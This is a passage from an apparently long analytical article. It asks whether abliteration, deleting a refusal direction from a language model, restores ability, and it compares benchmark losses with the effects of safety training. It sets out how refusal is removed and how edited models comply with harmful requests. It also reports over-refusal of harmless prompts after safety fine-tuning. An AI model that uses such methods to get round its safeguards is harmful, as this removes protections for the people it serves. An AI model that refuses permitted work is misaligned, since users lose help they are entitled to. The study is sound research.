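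Young chose edits that kept this figure low, but found that it did not predict how much ability a model had lost. Across 56 edited models, first-word divergence had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the average change in score. A measure that covered whole replies was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.48, so models whose full answers had drifted further tended to lose more. This makes sense because a program with a mistake in its twentieth line can start with the same word as one that works.

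Young tried a more thorough version of one edit on four models, to stop part of the refusal direction from returning. It reduced refusals further in all four, but Gemma 4 31B's HumanEval score fell from 92.7% to 39.7%, and its average over the five tests fell by 21.4 percentage points. OLMo 2 32B's average fell by 8.1 points. Both edits had passed the first-word check.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* reports the same mismatch. After the automated search, DeepSeek 7B had the lowest first-word divergence of the eight models measured, 0.043, yet it lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Mistral 7B had a divergence of 0.317, about seven times as large, and lost almost nothing. A developer who calls an edited model nearly identical to the original because its divergence is low hasn't shown that it can still do the same work.

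### What the scores mean for the three views

After a careful edit, scores usually stay about level on tests that the original model didn't refuse, even in some models that have lost nearly all their refusals. This fits the filter view quite well. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining models to comply, instead of deleting a direction, also left the models' general abilities close to the baseline.

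Cruder or broader edits to remove refusal do damage models, as do some thorough ones. The losses are mostly in tasks where one mistake spoils the answer, such as mathematics and programming, so a model can keep its MMLU score and still get worse at programming. Even careful edits may do slight damage, since scores fell by about half a point on average in both the 2024 and the 2026 results.

The unlocking view fits these results worst, because it predicts gains on these harmless tasks. Some individual scores rise, but the gains are small, and they don't recur across tests or grow as more refusal is removed. There could still be a gain of a fraction of a point, which would be too small for these tests to detect. The tests also can't show whether safety training suppressed some ability independently of the refusal direction, because deleting that direction wouldn't restore it.

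## What else changes when refusal is removed

Carefully editing a model to remove refusal has little effect on its scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but it does change other results. Edited models choose popular falsehoods more often. Models that reason at length can lose far more ability than ordinary chat models, and some edited models make different judgements on tasks that the originals never refused.

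### More popular misconceptions

One of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. The correct answer is that no scientific evidence shows they can, and the wrong answers include the claim that juice removes toxins.

In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with about half a point on the other main tests. Within every model family, the smallest model lost the most on TruthfulQA and the largest lost the least. The largest models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points.

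Newer models have lost more, so the problem does not appear to fade as models improve. The widely downloaded edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B barely changed on MMLU, but in a June 2026 test it scored lower than the original on both TruthfulQA measures. It rated the correct answer as most likely on 34.5% of questions, down from 40.3%, and gave true answers 51.4% of its total probability, down from 58.3%. The first score fell by 5.8 points and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

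Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, found almost the same split. They edited Llama 3.3 70B so that it would translate and summarise Swiss rulings on violent and sexual crimes. The edited model no longer refused any of that work, and its scores fell by 0.7 points on MMLU but by 7.1 on TruthfulQA.

The losses also depend on who makes the edit. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 altered copies of one Google model, made by different people with different methods. All 12 scored below the original on TruthfulQA, by 1.6 to 17.2 points.

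| Edited model | Change on a general test (points) | Change on TruthfulQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU: −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MMLU: −0.7 | −5.8 or −6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU: −0.7 | −7.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, least affected copy | MMLU-Pro: −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B, most affected copy | MMLU-Pro: −22.4 | −17.2 |

### Refusal topics or agreeableness?

Arditi and colleagues attribute the loss to questions on subjects close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracies and stereotypes. One of their examples is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise. The edited copy said there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic.

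Two other results link the loss of truthfulness to the removal of refusal. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model was retrained to remove its safety behaviour and its TruthfulQA score also fell, so the loss isn't limited to deleting a direction. Among the Gemma copies, the two that complied with the fewest harmful requests (24% and 46%) lost the least truthfulness (1.6 and 2.0 points).

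Removing refusal can't be the whole cause, though. One Gemma copy complied with 86% of harmful requests and lost 4.6 points, while another complied with 90% and lost 14.3. The second copy also did worse on most of the general tests, so some of its loss probably came from a rougher edit.

A question about juice fasts is also not close to anything a model would refuse. A second explanation is that the edit makes a model more agreeable, so it prefers whatever people commonly say. This explanation fits the UFO answer equally well, since the edited model went along with the user's premise. But when Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it corrected them and explained why the Earth is round.

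Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also gives this explanation only limited support. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that making three Qwen3.5 models less sycophantic did not consistently make them refuse more, and that random changes to the models sometimes increased refusal just as much. If one mechanism controlled both traits, they should have changed together. A weaker connection may still exist, because training the models to be more sycophantic did make them refuse less when each harmful request ended with a line urging them to comply.

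The experiment changed sycophancy and measured the effect on refusal, whereas abliteration starts by changing refusal. A more direct test would break down the TruthfulQA losses by subject. If the losses were concentrated in questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, the first explanation would be enough. If edited models also did worse on questions about nutrition and proverbs, something broader must have changed.

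Under either explanation, the edited model probably still stores the facts, because its MMLU score barely changes. However, it has become less likely to answer with them rather than with a popular myth.

### Reasoning models can lose much more

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, deleted a refusal direction from four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (a hard school mathematics competition) and BBEH Mini (a set of difficult reasoning puzzles). Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A 30% drop would take a model from solving 60% of the problems to solving 42%.

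Any one of these scores could be misleading. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single run at 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But if the edit had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 12 scores would fall only about 2% of the time.

Removing refusal from a reasoning model need not cause losses this large. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose where to make the deletion in each model by seeking the most compliance with harmful requests while keeping most replies coherent. They did not search for the edit that best preserved mathematics. Gemma 4 12B is also a reasoning model, and eight of its 12 altered copies stayed within 1.4 points of the original on GSM8K, but that test is much easier than AIME and might not reveal the same damage.

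### Refusal in the written chain of thought

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering with the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first and makes part of that decision there.

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed with each other much more than replies from different chains did, which would not happen if the model had settled whether to comply before it began to reason. In one of the models, the first sentence of the chain could determine whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1.

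In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated a reasoning model's chain of thought from its internal activations. They took 100 harmful requests that the 8-billion-parameter model always refused, shifted its activations away from refusal, and then varied what happened to the chain of thought.

| Chain of thought | Activations shifted during the reply? | Requests answered |
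|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten during the shift | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten during the shift | No | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model still refused most requests despite the shift in its activations. Removing the reasoning made the shift more effective, so the text had been helping to sustain the refusal. The last row shows that reasoning can also lead the model to comply. With a chain of thought written under the shift, the model answered nearly half of the requests even after the researchers stopped shifting its activations.

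An edit that stops such a model from refusing therefore has to change how it reasons about a request. The same weights produce its reasoning about a geometry problem, so the edit could plausibly harm both kinds of reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggest that refusal and general ability partly overlap in these models. Yang and colleagues tested only harmful requests on one model, so their results explain why refusal is harder to remove but don't measure any harm to its mathematical ability.

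### More than one refusal direction

A direction estimated from one part of a reasoning model's output may also fail to capture refusal in other parts. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated one direction from the end of the user's prompt and another from the chain of thought, and the two had little in common. Deleting the chain-of-thought direction worked far better on one model, while deleting the prompt direction worked somewhat better on the other three.

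Ordinary chat models have several refusal directions too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that assume the model has a body. Each kind had its own direction, and any two directions typically overlapped by 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical.

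Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, making a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a legal warning or a confused request for more detail. Joad and colleagues concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. Deleting directions gave similar results. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the direction for any single kind ended at most 14% of the refusals of harmful requests, while deleting one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 81%.

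Deleting more refusal directions puts more of the model's ability at risk, because each deletion may remove something useful. Suppose a signal that the model needs for arithmetic has an overlap of 0.3 with a refusal direction. Deleting that direction leaves about 95% of the signal's strength. Deleting five directions with the same overlap, at right angles to one another, leaves about 74% (the square root of 1 − 5 × 0.3²).

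It isn't settled whether removing refusal requires deleting several directions. Young reviews studies on both sides and notes that a model can represent refusal in many dimensions and still lose it when someone removes only one. Deleting several directions also can't fully explain the losses on AIME and the other reasoning tests, because Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted only one at a time. They estimated that direction by averaging over the whole chain of thought, so it may have included some of the activity the model uses to plan and check its work.

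### Reasoning that never ends

A reasoning model can also fail by repeating itself until it reaches the tester's length limit without giving an answer. The problem then counts as wrong.

Abliterlitics measured how often models failed to finish the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The most compliant of the 12 Gemma copies scored 66.9%, down from the original's 82.0%, mainly because it left more problems unfinished. It failed to finish 24.0% of them, compared with 7.6% for the original. On the problems that each model finished, the copy was right 88.0% of the time and the original 88.7%.

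The total score is the share of problems finished multiplied by the accuracy on those problems:

original: 0.924 × 0.887 = 0.820

edited copy: 0.760 × 0.880 = 0.669

If the copy had matched the original's accuracy on the problems it finished but still left more of them unfinished, it would have scored about 67.4%. Unfinished reasoning therefore accounts for all but about half a point of the 15.1-point fall.

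The edited copy's reasoning loops should count as a loss of capability, although Abliterlitics describes them as a separate kind of failure. Unlike a model that refuses a problem, a model stuck in a loop has tried to solve it and failed, and the user still gets no answer. The copy's steady accuracy on the problems it finishes may also hide some damage. If it tends to get stuck on harder problems, the ones it finishes are easier than average, and its accuracy on them should have been higher than the original's accuracy on the problems the original finished.

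The copy can still do the individual steps of a school mathematics problem, but it has become worse at finishing its reasoning. Removing refusal doesn't have to cause this. The worst of the 12 copies left 38.2% of problems unfinished, but eight left 6.9% to 8.6% unfinished, about the same as the original. One of those eight complied with 86% of harmful requests.

Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the same failure on harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B originally left 2.4% of its reasoning unfinished, which rose to 4.1% or 39.9% depending on which direction they deleted. Some of the unfinished reasoning looped and some turned into gibberish. They used the milder deletion for their mathematics and science tests, so endless reasoning probably explains only part of the losses on those tests.

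### More optimistic but no better at predicting

Fafuła's stock-market experiment tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an edited copy of each. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and made predictions about 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction. All four read the same analysts' reports and the same written debate between optimists and pessimists.

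Although the original models never refused the task, the edited copies predicted a rise in prices more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions were tested on the same market, so a rising market can't explain the difference. The edited copies also predicted a rise more often in the weeks when prices fell.

Fafuła had predicted this shift before collecting the data. The other findings are more exploratory. Each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own prediction, and the edited copies' sentences were longer by an average of 4.0 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. In these sentences, words expressing doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen, while words like "although" and "despite" became more common. The numerical confidence that the models stated, on a scale from 0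 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

None of the models showed any skill at predicting the market. The edited Gemma bet more heavily on a rise than the original did, so its choices gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the index of large companies rose and lost an average of 0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original lost an average of 0.04% in the rising weeks and gained 0.05% in the falling ones.

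The experiment is good evidence that these two edits changed more than refusal, but it doesn't prove that losing refusal caused the change. Fafuła did not test copies with a random direction deleted, so another change to the weights might have had the same effect. Both edited copies came from one publisher, huihui-ai, which also made the edited Qwen3.5-27B and the Gemma 4 12B copy that often failed to finish. All the predictions were in Polish and in a single role. Fafuła also notes that the shift may reflect general positivity and have little to do with finance.

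A downloaded edited model may also behave differently because of how it was packaged, rather than because of the editing. The edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions, and Fafuła had to discard a full set of results and start again. An earlier trial had compared two versions compressed with different software. Its main finding, that editing removes a model's doubt, held up only partly in the cleaner test.

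### Why an edited model might seem smarter

Fafuła did not ask anyone to rate the models' answers, so it is an inference that these changes affect users' impressions. A person who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. An edited model may give a longer explanation, mention uncertainty less often and accept the premise of the question. Many readers would take these as signs of understanding, even if the answer were no more accurate.

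An optimistic model can also be right more often by luck. Suppose shares rise in two thirds of weeks, and two models guess at random. One predicts a rise half the time and is right 50% of the time, while the other predicts a rise 62% of the time and is right 54% of the time. A user who followed both during a good year would conclude that the second model understood the market better, and would discover the mistake when prices fell.

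The inference has limits. Four extra words are hard to notice, and the edited Gemma stated slightly less confidence than the original. Outside the experiment, the only support for longer answers is anecdotal. Wuhrmann and colleagues mention that a technician who informally tried the edited Llama at the Swiss court found it wordier. A proper test would have people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, while someone else checked the same answers for accuracy. If people preferred the edited model's answers but those answers were no more accurate, the inference would be right.

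Some of the improvement that users notice may also be real. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.3 70B left out or softened disturbing details in 12.3% of its summaries of criminal rulings, compared with 3.7% for the edited copy. The measure is rough, because the model that rated the summaries did not agree very consistently with other raters and the two versions wrote summaries of different lengths. But when the researchers read some of the summaries, they also found cases where the original omitted crucial facts about an offence and the edited copy kept them. For a court clerk, the edited model's summary is better, though the original could presumably have written it too.

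## Does safety training lower ability in the first place?

Safety training can make a model less able, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how developers do it. Fine-tuning three reasoning models on a thousand short refusals cut their scores on a graduate science test by 15 to 23 percentage points. Other researchers have taught similar models to refuse with almost no loss. The unlocking view requires both that safety training lowers ability and that removing refusal restores it. There is fairly good evidence of losses, but almost none that removing refusal reverses them.

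### What InstructGPT lost

Researchers call any ability that a model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want an "alignment tax". In an early study of this loss, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models.

A few months later, OpenAI reported a substantial tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers trained InstructGPT to give answers that the second model scored highly. This last stage,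 called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.

The table shows scores for the largest version when the prompt included worked examples. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | With ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
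| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Preference training lowered the model's score by 17.8 points on reading comprehension and about 13 on translation. But on a test of whether one statement follows from another, its score rose from 61.4 to 71.1.

For the remedy shown in the last column, the researchers kept giving the model some ordinary text to predict during preference training, as in pretraining. This restored the reading comprehension score and most of the translation score. Another remedy was to penalise the model for drifting too far from the answers it gave before preference training. In a small version of the model, this penalty failed to reverse the losses even at 100 times its usual strength. The most likely explanation is that the model had been losing skills it no longer practised.

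Mixing in ordinary text didn't fully restore every score. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 during preference training, and adding ordinary text only raised it to 15.2.

### Large models that gained

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that the effect depended on model size. The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, then averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models scored lower after this training. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

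Programming followed the same pattern, although the gains for large models were modest. A well-chosen prompt alone raised the model's score slightly more than preference training did, so the training may mainly have helped the large models make better use of abilities they already had.

Bai and colleagues mention that the difference between large and small models may come from the training data. People had given feedback on replies written by the 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled what the large models already wrote and was less like the small models' own text. Research on reasoning models has since made this explanation more plausible.

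### Preference training is not the same as learning to refuse

InstructGPT's alignment tax came from something other than safety training, so we can learn very little from it about how much ability a model loses by learning to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. When they explicitly asked the finished model for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The model had few refusals for a jailbreak to remove, yet it had lost nearly 18 points on reading comprehension.

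Some of the caution that users blame on safety training can have other causes. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several unpredictable factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. They suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told their contractors to reward humility. Removing refusal from such a model might leave the hedging in place.

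Bai and colleagues trained their models to avoid harm and found a tension between that and helpfulness. They tested it on preference models, the programs that score replies during training. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest preference model became 7.4% less accurate at recognising the more helpful of two replies, compared with 1.5% for the largest. Larger models can evidently learn both aims with less interference. However, this test measures how well a model judges replies, and a model could get worse at that without getting worse at mathematics.

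Preference training also raised scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, in InstructGPT, Anthropic's large models and GPT-4. Abliterated models tend to lose points on the same test, so an edit that removes refusal may also undo some of the gains from preference training.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams before preference training and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the training had not significantly affected the model's capability.

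*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, compares the base and released versions of GPT-4. It reports that the base model scored 3% to 5% higher across a range of medical tests. On practice questions for the second stage of the US medical licensing exam, the base model got 90.6% right and the released model got 84.8%.

The two results may differ because of how the models had to answer. OpenAI let the model write an explanation before choosing an option, while the medical tests allowed only a single letter. A model trained for conversation could be at a disadvantage when it can't write an explanation first. The gap on the second-stage questions shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 2.0 when the prompt included five worked examples, which suggests that part of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the format. But the base model still led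 on most of the tests with examples, so OpenAI's flat average doesn't rule out losses in particular subjects.

GPT-4 did clearly lose calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the released model's confidence was a much poorer match. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports the same kind of loss in Meta's Llama 2 70B. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training can hurt calibration even when it improves accuracy.

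Learning to refuse may have little to do with this loss. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the stages of training separately. Instruction training, which teaches a model to do what the user asks, significantly damaged calibration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then had little further effect. The damage grew with longer fine-tuning and was worse when the training examples were artificial and poorly matched in style and content. It was smaller when the researchers trained only a small number of added weights.

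### The unicorn

Sébastien Bubeck's account of GPT-4 comes closer to the claim that safety training suppresses ability. Bubeck had early access to the model and asked successive versions to draw a unicorn by writing code. By his account, the drawings got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety. Analytics India Magazine cited this account in support of uncensored models. GPT-4 had no reason to refuse to draw a unicorn, so if the drawings did get worse, refusals can't explain it.

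The account comes from someone who saw versions of GPT-4 that few outsiders could use, and it is good reason to think that a harmless skill got worse during development. But it can't show that safety training was the cause. OpenAI's report describes adding safety prompts and extra rewards to the same reinforcement learning process that taught the model to follow instructions, so a version with more safety training probably differed in other ways too. The model was also changing quickly, and OpenAI ran different parts of its exam tests on versions from December 2022, February 2023 and March 2023.

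Drawings also vary from one attempt to the next, and no one has published a score for how much worse the unicorns became. Measuring the loss would require many drawings from each version and judges who didn't know which version had made them. The flat exam average doesn't contradict Bubeck, because none of the exams tested drawing with code.

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* similarly suggests that GPT-4 may have changed after its release because OpenAI prioritized safety over other abilities. It also quotes the researcher James Zou, who compares fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. The comparison fits the losses in InstructGPT well, but it applies to any fine-tuning, including the kind used to make uncensored models.

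### Reasoning models taught to refuse

*Safety Tax* provides the strongest evidence that learning to refuse can reduce ability. The study fine-tuned three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen model, each on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In DirectRefusal, each harmful request is followed by a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in per cent.

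| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After long safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

Training on short refusals lowered the scores of two of the models by about 15 points and that of s1.1-32B by about 23. At this accuracy, a score on the 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain losses of this size. The training also lowered s1.1-32B's scores on two mathematics tests, from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 12 to 4 out of 30 on a harder competition. The model's average over all three tests dropped by 31 points.

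The Qwen model scored 40.4% on GPQA before it was trained to reason at length. After learning short refusals, all three reasoning models fell to that level or below. The training may therefore have taught them to stop reasoning early, whether or not the request was harmful.

Models that lost more ability did not always become safer. Training on long safety reasoning reduced s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers to harmful questions from 60.4% to 30.8% and lowered its GPQA score by 7 points. The same training lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, but its rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO-32B lost ability without becoming safer, learning to refuse harmful requests cannot fully explain the loss. At least part of it must have come from the training data.

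### Why the style of the examples matters

DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point after training on the long safety examples, which originally came from another DeepSeek model. The researchers guessed that a model suffers less when the training text resembles its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a February 2026 paper by a team that included one of the same researchers, tested this idea.

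The researchers asked the model to put each safety example into its own words, then fine-tuned it on the results. They used the original example whenever a rewrite rambled on without ending or commented on the task instead of doing it. The training content was nearly the same as before, but most of it was now in the model's own style.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on four reasoning tests. One of the four tests was different for the 32-billion-parameter model, so its averages can't be compared with those in the other rows.

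| Model and safety examples | Before safety training | Original examples | Rewritten examples | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |

Rewriting helped with all three sets of examples, though much less with STAR-1. The models stayed nearly as safe. With DirectRefusal, for instance, the smaller model replied safely to 96.3% of harmful requests on average after training on the rewritten examples, and 99.5% after training on the originals.

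To separate style from the amount of training, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many they rewrote. As the rewritten share rose from none to all, the model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and its answers to mathematics problems became more like those it gave before safety training. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar text causes much of the loss in ability, at least when researchers fine-tune a finished model on examples of refusal.

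A lighter form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, avoided the loss. With rewritten examples, the smaller model's average score on the reasoning tests rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and its rate of safe replies rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the result contradicts the suggestion in *Safety Tax* that the trade-off is unavoidable.

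Some of the original loss may also be over-refusal, with models refusing problems they could still solve. The researchers found that models trained on the original examples kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They said this repetition explained why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with earlier answers.

On a set of harmless prompts that tests for over-refusal, the smaller model answered all of them before safety training and only 49.8% after training on DirectRefusal. The paper doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts among the wrong math answers, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 57.8% to 18.5% reflects lost ability.

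A model needs very little training to learn to refuse requests. After just ten examples from DirectRefusal, the model's rate of safe replies rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. The researchers conclude that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that the examples mainly activated this ability. If so, most of the remaining 990 examples added little safety, but each could have weakened behavior the model had learned earlier.

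### Training safety and reasoning together

The method in *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, is designed to prevent the loss during training. At each step, it calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, g. If the two changes conflict, so that s·g is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

s′ = s − g(s·g)/(g·g)

Suppose a model has only two weights. Reasoning would improve with a change of g = (1, 0), and safety with a change of s = (−2, 3). Then s·g is −2, and the corrected safety change is (0, 3). The model still becomes safer through the change to the second weight, but safety training no longer changes the first weight in a way that harms reasoning. Abliteration uses the same arithmetic to remove a direction from a model's activations.

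The researchers gave three versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Parameters | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

General ability stayed about level while safety improved greatly. Five other safety methods in the same comparison lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Those losses matter, but they are far smaller than those in *Safety Tax*.

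Some losses don't show in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell by 6 points on one programming test, although that test seems to have fewer than 200 problems. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The researchers also trained a 671-billion-parameter model, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a fall of that size is probably more than noise.

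The level averages also do not quite prove that learning to refuse left ability intact. The training included mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety examples, so the models practised some of the skills the tests measure, which could hide a small loss. Without the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 3.6 lower in programming than with the full method.

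### What large developers do

Most of these experiments add safety training to a finished model, often with no other kind of data. Large developers have more ways to avoid losing ability, and *Safety Tax* describes its procedure as a simplified version of theirs. It quotes DeepSeek's account of training R1, in which a late stage aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". A model trained on mathematics and refusals together should lose less mathematical ability than one trained only on refusals.

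No major developer appears to have published a comparison of a released model with its helpful-only version on general benchmarks. Anthropic has used its helpful-only models to measure dangerous abilities instead.

Bai and colleagues came close to testing this in 2022. They trained some models to be only helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless, and had people compare the replies. The models trained for both were still very helpful. But the main benchmark results compare those models with ones that had no preference training, so any ability lost by learning to avoid harm can't be separated from ability gained by learning to help.

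The GPT-4 comparisons have the same limitation, because the base model had no instruction training either. A flat exam average could mean that safety training did not lower ability, or that it did and instruction training made up for the loss. Without helpful-only scores, how much safety training lowers the ability of today's leading models remains unknown. The *SAVeR²* results suggest that the loss can be small, but not that every developer has kept it small.

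### Masked or overwritten

Removing refusal can restore an ability only if it is still in the weights. An ability is masked if the model could still use it but normally doesn't, and overwritten if training has changed the weights that made it possible. For example, a model trained to refuse all chemistry questions may still be able to answer them, but a model that has become worse at translation because later training didn't include it may need to be trained on it again.

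Abliteration can't restore an ability that safety training overwrote. It removes the refusal direction, a list of a few thousand numbers that doesn't contain the values the model's billions of weights had before that training.

Deleting the refusal direction would probably not restore all masked ability. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score from 80% to 70%, with four points lost to refusing harmless questions, three to ending long reasoning too soon, and three to overwritten skills. Deleting the refusal direction could recover the four points lost to refusals. It would recover the three lost to short reasoning only if the same direction also controlled how long the model reasons, and it could not recover the three lost to overwritten skills. The edited model would likely score at most 74%, and less if the edit caused other damage.

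| Kind of loss | Would deleting the refusal direction help? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmless questions | Yes | A clearer request, or better safety training |
| The model stops reasoning too early | Only if the same direction causes it | A prompt asking for longer reasoning, or retraining |
| Training overwrote the skill | No | Retraining on the skill |

The existing evidence suggests that training can either mask an ability or overwrite it. The Llama models that Nikolić and colleagues trained to refuse mathematics recovered most of their accuracy once retrained to answer, so that ability had mostly been masked. The version of InstructGPT trained only on people's preferences was 20.6 points behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension without worked examples in the prompt, and still 17.8 points behind with them. Examples might have restored the skill if it had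 only been masked, so it may have been overwritten, or masked in a way that a few examples couldn't undo.

Researchers could settle the question for at least one kind of safety training by deleting the refusal direction from a safety-trained copy of s1.1-32B from *Safety Tax* and giving it GPQA again. If its score rose from 35% to nearly 59%, the training had masked the model's ability, and the unlocking view would be right about that model. If it refused less but still scored 35%, the ability was probably overwritten, or masked by something other than refusal. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so the experiment would need little computing time, but none of these papers reports it.

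Studies that remove refusal from released models have mostly found that test scores barely change, so removing it did not noticeably restore any ability those models had lost.

### Calibration and variety

Removing refusal might still restore something that accuracy scores don't measure, such as calibration or the variety of a model's answers. No published study appears to have tested whether deleting the refusal direction restores either.

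For calibration, the usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right. It gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.1. A well-calibrated model would score close to zero. Researchers could test the unlocking view by calculating this error on the same questions for a base model, its released version and an abliterated copy.

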